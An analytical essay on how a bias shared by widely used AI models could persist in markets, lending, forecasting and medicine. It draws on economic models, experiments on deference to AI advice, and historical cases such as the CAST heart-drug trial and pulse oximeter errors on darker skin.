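In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded that when research is costly, prices cannot reflect everything that anyone could find out. If they did, research would earn nothing, nobody would pay for it, and new information would stop reaching prices. Some mispricing has to remain to reward the people who find it. Grossman and Stiglitz called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

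The toy market in the previous section shows how much might remain. A popular AI model values a share at 110, the share is really worth 100, and the price is 100 + 10s, where s is the proportion of capital that follows the model. Now suppose that finding out the true value costs an investor c for every share traded. Selling short earns 10s per share, so research pays as long as 10s is more than c. If investors take up research when it pays and go back to free advice when it doesn't, the market settles where 10s = c:

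| Cost of research per share (c) | Capital that still does its own research | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 101 |
| 2 | 80% | 102 |
| 5 | 50% | 105 |
| 10 or more | 0% | 110 |

On this reasoning, markets shrink a large shared bias only until the error in the price equals the cost of research. The remaining error is the same for a larger bias. If the model valued the share at 120 and research cost 2, investors with 90% of the capital would do their own research and the price would still be 102. But a bias smaller than the cost of research survives in full, because nobody can profit from finding it.

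The example assumes that the model's followers don't notice they are overpaying. If they did, more of them would do research and the price would be closer to 100. The example also leaves out the risks of betting against a crowd, which would keep the price further from 100.

AI can also make research cheaper, for example by summarizing thousands of company filings. That would reduce the mispricing, provided the summaries don't have the same bias as the valuations. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that returns became less predictable this way as more investors used language models. Grossman and Stiglitz would have expected this, because processing the news earns little when everyone can do it cheaply. The remaining reward comes from having information the models don't have.

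Research is also worth paying for only if people can't work out from the price what the researchers learned. Economists usually assume that some people trade at random, which hides the researchers' trades. The standard theory also assumes that traders' appetite for risk stays the same however rich they are. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows that if this appetite grows with wealth, prices reveal only part of what the researchers know, so research can keep its value even without random trading.

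### When ignoring your own evidence makes sense

Some people already have independent evidence and still don't act on it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained why this can be rational. In an informational cascade, once people have seen what others did, their best choice is to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

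Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a share. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier investors' choices but not their evidence. If the first two buy, the third will infer that both had favorable evidence, which outweighs her own even if hers is unfavorable. She buys, and everyone after her buys for the same reason. If investors trust their own evidence whenever the rest is evenly balanced, the chance that they all end up making the wrong choice is

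0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.5%

The 15.5% chance of error is lower than the 30% for one investor alone. But it stays the same however many investors join, whereas a majority vote of a hundred independent investors would almost never be wrong.

A popular AI model can have the same effect without anybody going first. Say the model is right 90% of the time. When it contradicts an investor's own evidence, the chance that the model is right is

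(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

It therefore makes sense for each investor to follow the model. But if a thousand investors do so, they all make the same mistake one time in ten, even though combining their own evidence would have revealed it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a little new public information can reverse a cascade. In the example with the first two buyers, one unfavorable public report as reliable as an investor's private evidence would make later investors use their own evidence again. It would take three such reports to outweigh the AI model. A mistake that starts with a trusted model may therefore be harder to reverse than an ordinary fad.

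Good advice can also stop people from gathering evidence that would have improved their decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a perfectly rational person who hears the advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. The advice never makes the final decision worse on average if only two situations are possible, but it can if there are three. In the paper's example, a treatment greatly helps 10% of patients, slightly helps 30% and harms 60%. Informative advice can leave a doctor confident enough to skip tests she would otherwise have done, which makes her decisions worse on average. She is still better off by her own reckoning because she saves the cost of the tests, but her patients are worse off.

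### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population in which some people put effort into finding out for themselves what works, and others avoid that effort by copying somebody. The world changes from time to time, so a copied answer may be out of date. While copiers are rare, they do better than people who find out for themselves, because most of the people they copy have checked. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their answers get worse. Copying stops spreading when it does no better than finding out for oneself. At that point the average person is no better off than if copying had been impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

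Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added AI to a simulation of Rogers' paradox. The simulation had 1,000 people and a 1% chance at each step that the best behavior would change. People who tried to discover the best behavior succeeded about 63% of the time, after allowing for the penalty for trying. The AI system learned from the whole population at once, and anyone could copy it without penalty. In the long run, the population did no better than when everyone had to learn alone. This held even when copying the AI carried a smaller penalty or was more reliable than copying another person.

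Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, calculated how many people would keep finding things out. A right answer is worth 1. People who do their own research are always right but pay c, while people who ask the model pay nothing and are right with probability a. Since people switch to whichever pays more, the model's accuracy settles at

a = 1 − c

If research costs 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate. As in the toy market, the error that remains equals the cost of research.

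The model learns from what people write, and a fraction u of facts changes between one version and the next. If h is the proportion of people who do research, accuracy holds steady when

a = (1 − u)[h + (1 − h)a]

If u is 5% and a is 0.7, h is about 12%, so about one person in eight keeps researching. This assumes that the model gives each answer as often as it appears in its training text. If the model always gives the majority answer, its accuracy is still 70%, but research has to supply 32% of the text instead of 12%, because a new fact takes longer to become the majority view.

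The paradox weakens if research costs some people more than others. In Le's example with costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70, and those with the highest costs gain most. Checking helps even more. If people can test an answer against the world at a cost of 0.05, and do their own research when it fails, accuracy rises to 93%. To catch a bias that models share, people would have to check the answer against something like a company's accounts, since a similar model might repeat the mistake.

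These results come from theory and simulation, and real people may not choose well between asking and researching. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) resolved a version of the paradox by steering simulated people towards the best way to learn. But real users chose poorly when allowed to pick among several assistants for a question-answering task. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) are more pessimistic than Rogers. In their model, people can end up worse off than before AI existed, because AI systems trained partly on AI output deteriorate (a later section covers this).

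### How public knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a decline that can reinforce itself. In the paper's model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. A person who makes an effort to learn gets a private signal about their own case and also produces a "thin" public signal, a small contribution to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes an obscure bug may post the solution online. Each contribution is too small to motivate anyone's effort, but the community pools them all.

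AI advice replaces the private signal, so people make less effort and contribute less to general knowledge. If X is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its error), it changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes each period.

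Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge. When general knowledge falls, effort therefore becomes less rewarding, so people make less effort and general knowledge falls further. How far both fall depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. If ε is 4, a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about a third.

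The threshold for collapse is also ε = 4. When X is close to zero, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With ε = 2, people's effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. With ε = 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

Below the threshold, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge without destroying it. Above the threshold, a community can settle either at a high level of general knowledge or at none, and more accurate AI makes the second outcome more likely. Once the AI is accurate enough, that outcome is the only one possible. In both cases, raising accuracy beyond a certain limit makes people worse off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarizes the proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let knowledge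 recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Pooling knowledge better also helps, but the accuracy a community can tolerate grows only logarithmically with the number of people who pool their knowledge.

The AI in this model has no bias, but the model is still relevant to shared bias because people who stop learning also lose the ability to notice when AI is wrong. An investor who has never learned to read a balance sheet can't tell that a chatbot has misread one.

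Critics have concentrated on the model's assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in each generation is identical and learns only for private benefit. Real communities include experienced people whose aim is to preserve and pass on knowledge, as grandmothers did in human evolution. AI doesn't remove their reason to make an effort. If they add a constant amount g to the public signal, the equation becomes

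1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe + g) + Σ²

and X can no longer settle at zero. Even a small g helps a good deal. If Σ² is 1, X can never exceed 1, and a g of only 0.01 would hold it at about 0.10 if everyone else stopped learning. This is a convincing answer to the prediction of total collapse. But a tenth of the possible precision would still be a serious loss, and Robbins's experts have to keep forming their own judgements instead of asking the model.

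Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise several other objections:

- Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the whole result depends. It is probably low for doctors and lawyers, who need licenses and can be sued, and may be high elsewhere.
- AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. It can also help people publish what they learn.
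- The model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds, so it can't count new skills that AI might create.
- People have often worried that new technology would weaken thinking. Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful.
- No company wants to make its own product less accurate, so a cap would need international agreement.

The second objection is the most damaging, because enough new knowledge from AI could outweigh what people stop contributing. Acemoglu and colleagues considered AI that generates its own data. They found that knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero, and their other conclusions hold unless such data is a perfect substitute for human effort. For shared bias, it also matters whether anyone tests the new knowledge. A laboratory can compare a predicted protein structure with the real one, but it can't test a forecast of next year's loan losses that way.

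The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This could mean programmers were sharing less knowledge, or had moved the same discussions to private chats. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the problem is worse than the model implies, because markets already pay well for predictions about individuals and badly for checking and replicating claims. If he is right, the people best placed to find a shared bias are poorly paid for that work.

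### Whether money makes people think for themselves

Two recent sets of experiments suggest that paying people for accuracy only partly restores their independence from AI. If people deferred to AI only because thinking is tiresome, paying them should restore their independence fully.

Shaw and Nave, in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their third main experiment, which had 450 participants, some people got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants.

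That looks like a substantial recovery, but everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and there the incentives helped even more:

| | No incentives | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |

The faulty chatbot lowered people's scores by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback, and by 19 with them. Pay and feedback improved people's reasoning overall but didn't close this gap. Shaw and Nave combined the two, so we can't tell which did more. Unlike the participants, few investors or lenders learn within seconds whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the university's own account of the research, adds that people who trusted AI more were less likely to question its mistakes.

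In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people would still admit ignorance. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle. The AI model they used nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

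In their fourth experiment, the researchers reminded participants of these stakes before every question:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often and gave more right answers. In the final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden the AI more often. But people with AI still declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people without it. The table implies that people with AI and stakes lost about 6 cents per question and those without AI about half a cent, although they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

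People can limit a mistake caused by shared bias without knowing the right answer. An investor who has no evidence can say "I don't know" and stay out of the market, rather than buy on a chatbot's advice and push a wrong price further from its true value.

The stakes were small, though, and the questions were designed to make the AI fail. Deferring makes more sense when the model is usually right, and the researchers didn't test whether people would admit ignorance more often in that case. Professionals with more at stake may behave differently. Spiro found little sign that skilled forecasters moved towards AI models' errors, although that study was too small to rule it out.

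### The cost of being wrong alone

At work, people are often judged against their colleagues as well as on their accuracy. Suppose a bank analyst suspects that the AI model everyone uses is wrong about a borrower. Being wrong along with everyone else would cost her 1 unit of reputation, and being wrong alone would cost 5. Being right alone would earn her 2, and being right with everyone else would earn nothing. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, disagreeing with it pays only when

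2p − 5(1 − p) > −p

which means that p has to be above 62.5%. If she cared only about accuracy, she would disagree at anything above 50%. So an analyst who is 60% sure that the model is wrong will still go along with it.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained in "Herd Behavior and Investment" why employers might reasonably punish a lone mistake more than a shared one. If good analysts tend to see the same evidence, an analyst who fails alone looks incompetent rather than unlucky. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) makes the related argument that advisers hold back some worthwhile but risky recommendations because safe advice reveals nothing about their ability. Where most of a profession uses the same AI model, repeating its answer may become the safe advice.

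Experiments suggest that this pressure exists but doesn't always favor AI. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), people felt more regret when they had departed from their group's norm on using AI. It made no significant difference whether the norm came from colleagues or bosses. But following AI advice caused more regret than following human advice, so blaming a chatbot for a bad decision may be a weaker excuse than blaming a colleague.

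Concern about appearances can even discourage people from using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment on a large online labor platform that randomly varied whether evaluators could see how much workers relied on AI. When evaluators could see this, workers used AI less, for fear of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, and performed worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people's concern about how others see them could distort their decisions even when neither money nor careers were at stake.

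This reluctance might preserve some independent judgement, but it might just lead people to hide their use of AI. If three analysts privately consult the same model and present its answer as their own, their manager will think they reached the same conclusion independently.

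## How fast outcomes reveal a mistake

Even when every analyst relies on the same model, outcomes can expose its bias, as the exporters' missed payments did in the bank example.

Outcomes reveal a mistake only if they arrive while the answer still matters. People also have to be able to trace them to the decision and rule out luck and other causes. And somebody has to measure them without relying on the models that made the mistake.

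### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied when experience makes people's intuitions more accurate. He called a learning environment "kind" if people get plenty of accurate feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid fever early. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands and was spreading the disease himself.

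*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error. The main example is a manager who hires people by test score. A manager who hires only high scorers never finds out how low scorers would have done. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, they do well and the test looks better than it is. Collecting more data in the same way might not help, because the mismatch is systematic.

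Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The paper cites a 1992 review that found real skill among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff.

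Skill can also vary within one job. Finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein think this makes them overconfident. AI models could cause a similar problem if a good record of forecasting monthly sales leads people to trust their forecasts for the next decade.

### How many outcomes it takes

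A single outcome reveals little about the quality of a decision, because luck also affects the outcome. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. A restaurant with a 90% chance of surviving may still close.

Suppose a model predicts that 50% of the new restaurants a bank lends to will still be open in five years, and the true figure is 49%. The number of outcomes needed to detect the bias is about

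n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the predicted rate and d is the bias. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no bias. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a bias that is really there. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.01, n is 19,600. Larger biases are much easier to find: 5 points takes 784 outcomes, and 10 points takes 196.

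A bank that lends to 5,000 restaurants a year would need about four years to make 19,600 loans, and another five to learn how the last of them turned out. If many banks used the same model and pooled their records, they could make the loans in a few months, which is one advantage of monoculture, but they would still have to wait five years for the last outcomes. A restaurant that opened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 won't reach five years in business until November 2027, and the model ChatGPT used at launch was replaced long ago.

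Learning that an old model was biased is still useful if its successor has the same bias. Cao and colleagues found that much of ChatGPT's error on Chinese shares persisted in a newer variant. The bank could also test a new model on old applications. But a model trained on recent text may know which industries have since collapsed, so it would look more accurate on those applications than it will be on new ones.

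The 19,600 figure also assumes that restaurants succeed or fail independently, but a recession closes many of them at once. The formula for the effective number of independent judges also applies to outcomes. If the correlation between any two restaurants opened in the same year is only 0.01, that year's restaurants count as at most 100 independent outcomes. Detecting a one-point bias would then take 196 years of openings, and detecting a 10-point bias would take about two. Comparing two groups of restaurants in the same year helps because a recession affects both, but the comparison can only reveal a bias that differs between the groups.

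The study of Chinese shares has this weakness. It covered 4,978 companies, but all the forecasts were for the same day. If the whole market had been 14% higher that day, ChatGPT's forecasts would have been about right on average and DeepSeek's would have been too low.

Bank regulators have long known about the delay. American guidance from 2011 told banks to check long-range models against outcomes, but also to use "early warning" measures soon after introducing a model (FDIC, 2024). For a loan, one such measure would be a missed payment in the first few months. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that guidance in April 2026. It still describes comparing models' outputs with real outcomes, but it isn't binding and doesn't cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

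### Applicants who never get a chance

Some outcomes are never observed. Hedden and Raghavan pointed out that, on hiring platforms, nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a case from when he was a graduate student advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower repaid, but he couldn't do this when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made. The more often the software would have approved loans that officers refused, the less anyone can know about how it would perform by itself.

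Suppose every lender's model predicts that 95% of shopkeepers and 85% of taxi drivers will repay, when in fact 85% of shopkeepers and 95% of taxi drivers will. The lenders approve anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90%. Shopkeepers get loans, and about 50 loans would be enough to reveal that they default three times as often as predicted. Taxi drivers get no loans, so the lenders' records contain nothing about them and the mistake could last indefinitely. A lender could test the prediction by approving about 80 taxi drivers. About 12 of them would default if the models were right, compared with about four if the true repayment rate were 95%.

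Retraining doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a lender who retrains only on accepted applicants can end up with a model as far as possible from the right one. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to one type and 10% to another. The model has a single setting, which raises the predicted repayment of the rarer type and lowers that of the common type. With complete records, the best setting is zero, which treats both types alike. At any setting above zero, the lender accepts only the rarer type, sees them all repay, and retrains the model to favor them as strongly as it can, so the other 90% never get a loan.

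Real models are more flexible than this, so the example shows only how bad the error can get. Valdrighi and Valera's team also proposed a remedy, which is to train the model for the worst case within a plausible range of repayment rates for refused applicants. In their lending experiments, models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained on complete records.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

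Disagreement between lenders can supply some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses differences between human decision-makers to compare their judgements with a model's predictions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also relies on such differences, since an applicant refused by one lender might have got a loan from another. But if all the lenders use the same model, they refuse the same people, and nobody makes the loans that would have exposed the mistake.

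### When the model affects its own score

Predictions can also change the outcomes people use to check them. In a passage quoted by Didau, who writes about teaching, Hogarth contrasts weather forecasters, whose forecasts don't affect the weather, with doctors, who act on their diagnoses and so change what happens to the patient. If a model predicts an infection and the doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient may stay well and the prediction may look like a false alarm.

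The record of the outcome may be wrong as well. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a model that also misses it will look accurate when researchers compare it with the doctors' diagnoses. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't reveal such a bias, because a difference between groups in the records could be real or come from biased diagnoses. Checking the diagnoses against other health outcomes can sometimes help, but detecting the bias may require an experiment designed for that purpose.

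The same thing happens more directly when AI does the scoring. A company that chooses staff with a model and then uses a similar model to write their performance reviews may find that its choices were excellent. Kim and colleagues found this effect in exam questions, where an AI judge marked other models' answers right when they shared its mistakes. (User ratings measure whether people liked an answer, which is a different problem that a later section covers.)

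### From software tests to public policy

Fields differ widely in how soon outcomes arrive and how clear they are. The waiting times here are rough:

| Field | Usual wait | How clear the outcome is |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Seconds to minutes | Clear for whatever the tests cover |
| Weather | Hours to days | Clear, and the forecast doesn't affect it |
| Forecasting contests | Days to months | Clear if the question is precise |
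| Lending | Months to years | Clear for loans made, missing for loans refused |
| Hiring | Months to years | Often a manager's opinion, and missing for people rejected |
| Diagnosis | Hours to years | Treatment changes it, and the record may be wrong |
| Policy | Years to decades | Many other causes, and rarely a good comparison |

The blog post *Kind and Wicked* (2024) calls computer science a kind environment because programming tools flag errors immediately. The tools do catch typing mistakes this quickly, but a flaw in the design of a large system may not show for years. Kahneman and Klein mention that even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. At the other extreme, they cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

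A shared AI bias is therefore likely to survive longest in policy advice and in decisions to turn people away. Some of the most widely shared medical errors also lasted for years, as the next section describes.

### AI models in forecasting contests

Metaculus, the site that supplied Spiro's questions, also holds contests for bots, programs that use AI models to predict real events. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the main contest repeats every four months and a smaller one runs every two weeks. A team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of bots scored against them, with zero meaning that both did equally well:

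| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four seasons. By summer 2026 their lead was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different contest.

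The summer team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so choosing bots by their record worked much better than adding more of them. Some of the difference may be luck, since the top ten in any contest probably includes a few lucky bots. But Metaculus learned from outcomes which bots to trust, and it could not have learned that from a vote among the bots.

Bots that score near zero could still be biased, because the professionals could be making the same mistake. Finding a bias that both share requires comparing the forecasts with what happened. Spiro found that three older models overestimated the chance of events by 7 to 14 percentage points. By the formula above, detecting a bias of that size takes roughly 100 to 400 unrelated questions, which one or two seasons could supply.

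### A sepsis tool that hospitals didn't check

Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, so hospitals should be able to quickly test a tool that predicts it. Yet the first version of Epic's sepsis tool, whose failures Narayanan and Kapoor described, was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it performed poorly.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of Epic's sepsis tool, covering 922,754 cases. The tool had a 0.65 chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across evaluations, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence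 that the tool would work well at another.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that few researchers had evaluated it since. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* did so, covering 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, but most of its warnings could still be false. For example, if 2% of patients have sepsis, and a tool catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, only about one in seven of its warnings will be correct. The researchers found that the new version's warnings were unreliable in this way and that it created a heavy burden of alerts.

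Hundreds of American hospitals use the second version. The same researchers write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

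## Shared expert errors in medicine and science

Doctors have long adopted treatments that nobody had tested properly. Medicine and science have ways to catch such mistakes, such as clinical trials, peer review and attempts to repeat experiments. The record of these methods gives some idea of how long an error lasts when most experts share it, and what ends it.

### How often trials overturn standard care

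A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler alternative. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it and 138 (38%) supported it. The rest were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals of established practices among 3,017 trials. Roughly 1,640 of the trials tested established practices, and about 24% of those ended in a reversal. The researchers dropped 19 other candidate reversals because a later review of the evidence contradicted them.

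One of the 396 concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more side effects. Another concerned surgery for torn knee cartilage, which American surgeons were performing more than 465,000 times a year. A 2013 trial found that, for patients who also had arthritis, starting with physical therapy worked about as well as surgery.

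Neither percentage measures how much of medicine is wrong. Researchers probably test practices that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. But many practices have never been tested well. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence.

The reversals partly support the optimistic view, because they show that a randomized trial can expose an error the whole profession shares. Chance decides who gets the treatment, and researchers then count the clots or deaths in each group, so the count doesn't depend on what doctors believe.

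But somebody has to doubt a practice enough to pay for a trial, and manufacturers seldom do, because they have little reason to test a product that is already selling well. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of all trials in a large American registry.

Doctors also have to act on the result. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that doctors abandon established practices slowly and with resistance. Prasad and Ioannidis warn in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (2014) that committed supporters of a practice may misread or distort the evidence against it.

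### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many reasoned that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

There were already reasons for doubt. American regulators approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. CAST began in 1987 in response.

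The researchers gave flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. They stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients taking them had died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

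Doctors could easily miss an effect this large because each treated only a small number of patients. Suppose 3% of untreated patients and 7.5% of treated patients die within ten months. A doctor who treats 20 patients should expect 1.5 deaths instead of 0.6, but more than half the time will see one or none. Some people die after a heart attack whatever their doctor does, so one death wouldn't look suspicious. Meanwhile, the doctor could see on every patient's heart trace that the extra beats had gone. This quick feedback on the wrong outcome made the drugs look successful.

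Asking colleagues wouldn't have helped doctors much, because their colleagues were seeing the same reassuring heart traces. Only the placebo group could show how many patients would have died without the drugs.

After the results came out, regulators added their strongest warning to flecainide's label. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, doctors switched from this class of drugs to another, and flecainide's use was limited for decades because of CAST. For flecainide, the error lasted about four years, from approval to the halt of the trial, although doctors had been suppressing extra beats with other drugs before that.

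The correction may have gone too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result to patients CAST hadn't studied, such as those with stable coronary disease or thickened heart muscle. If so, they replaced one shared error with a smaller one in the opposite direction. The new error would be harder to find, because patients who never get a drug, like borrowers who never get a loan, leave no record.

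### Oximeters that misread darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also affects the light, so the device's software has to allow for it. Doctors can check the reading against a blood sample from an artery.

*Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on medical devices in the COVID-19 pandemic, mentions a 1987 study that found oximeters less accurate on darker skin. Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported a similar problem in 1990 in patients on ventilators. As they recount in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Tobin and Jubran, 2022), keeping the oximeter reading at 92% ensured a safe oxygen level in about 92% of their White patients but only half of their Black patients.

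Jubran and Tobin believed the cause was that manufacturers had calibrated oximeters mostly on White volunteers, and they urged companies to collect data from Black patients. In 2022, 31 years later, they wrote that they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to build an adjusted formula into its devices.

In 2005 another team reported the error in an anesthesiology journal. Michael Sjoding, a lung specialist at the University of Michigan, told Medical Xpress (2020) that people at the time hadn't considered the findings "significant enough to change practice".

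Sjoding and his colleagues showed in 2020 how often the error hid a dangerous shortage of oxygen. They took patients whose oximeter readings were between 92% and 96%, which looks acceptable, and checked how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed less than 88%:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

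*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* combined 14 studies and estimated that oximeters read about 1.5 percentage points too high for Black patients, though it rated the evidence as low-certainty. An average error this small is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal near the thresholds doctors act on.

For example, say a patient's true oxygen level is 87% and the doctor gives extra oxygen if the reading is below 92%. The oximeter misses the problem if it reads at least 5 points too high. If its errors follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points too high and a standard deviation of 2 points, it misses about 7% of such patients. If the average and standard deviation both rise to 3 points, it misses about 25%.

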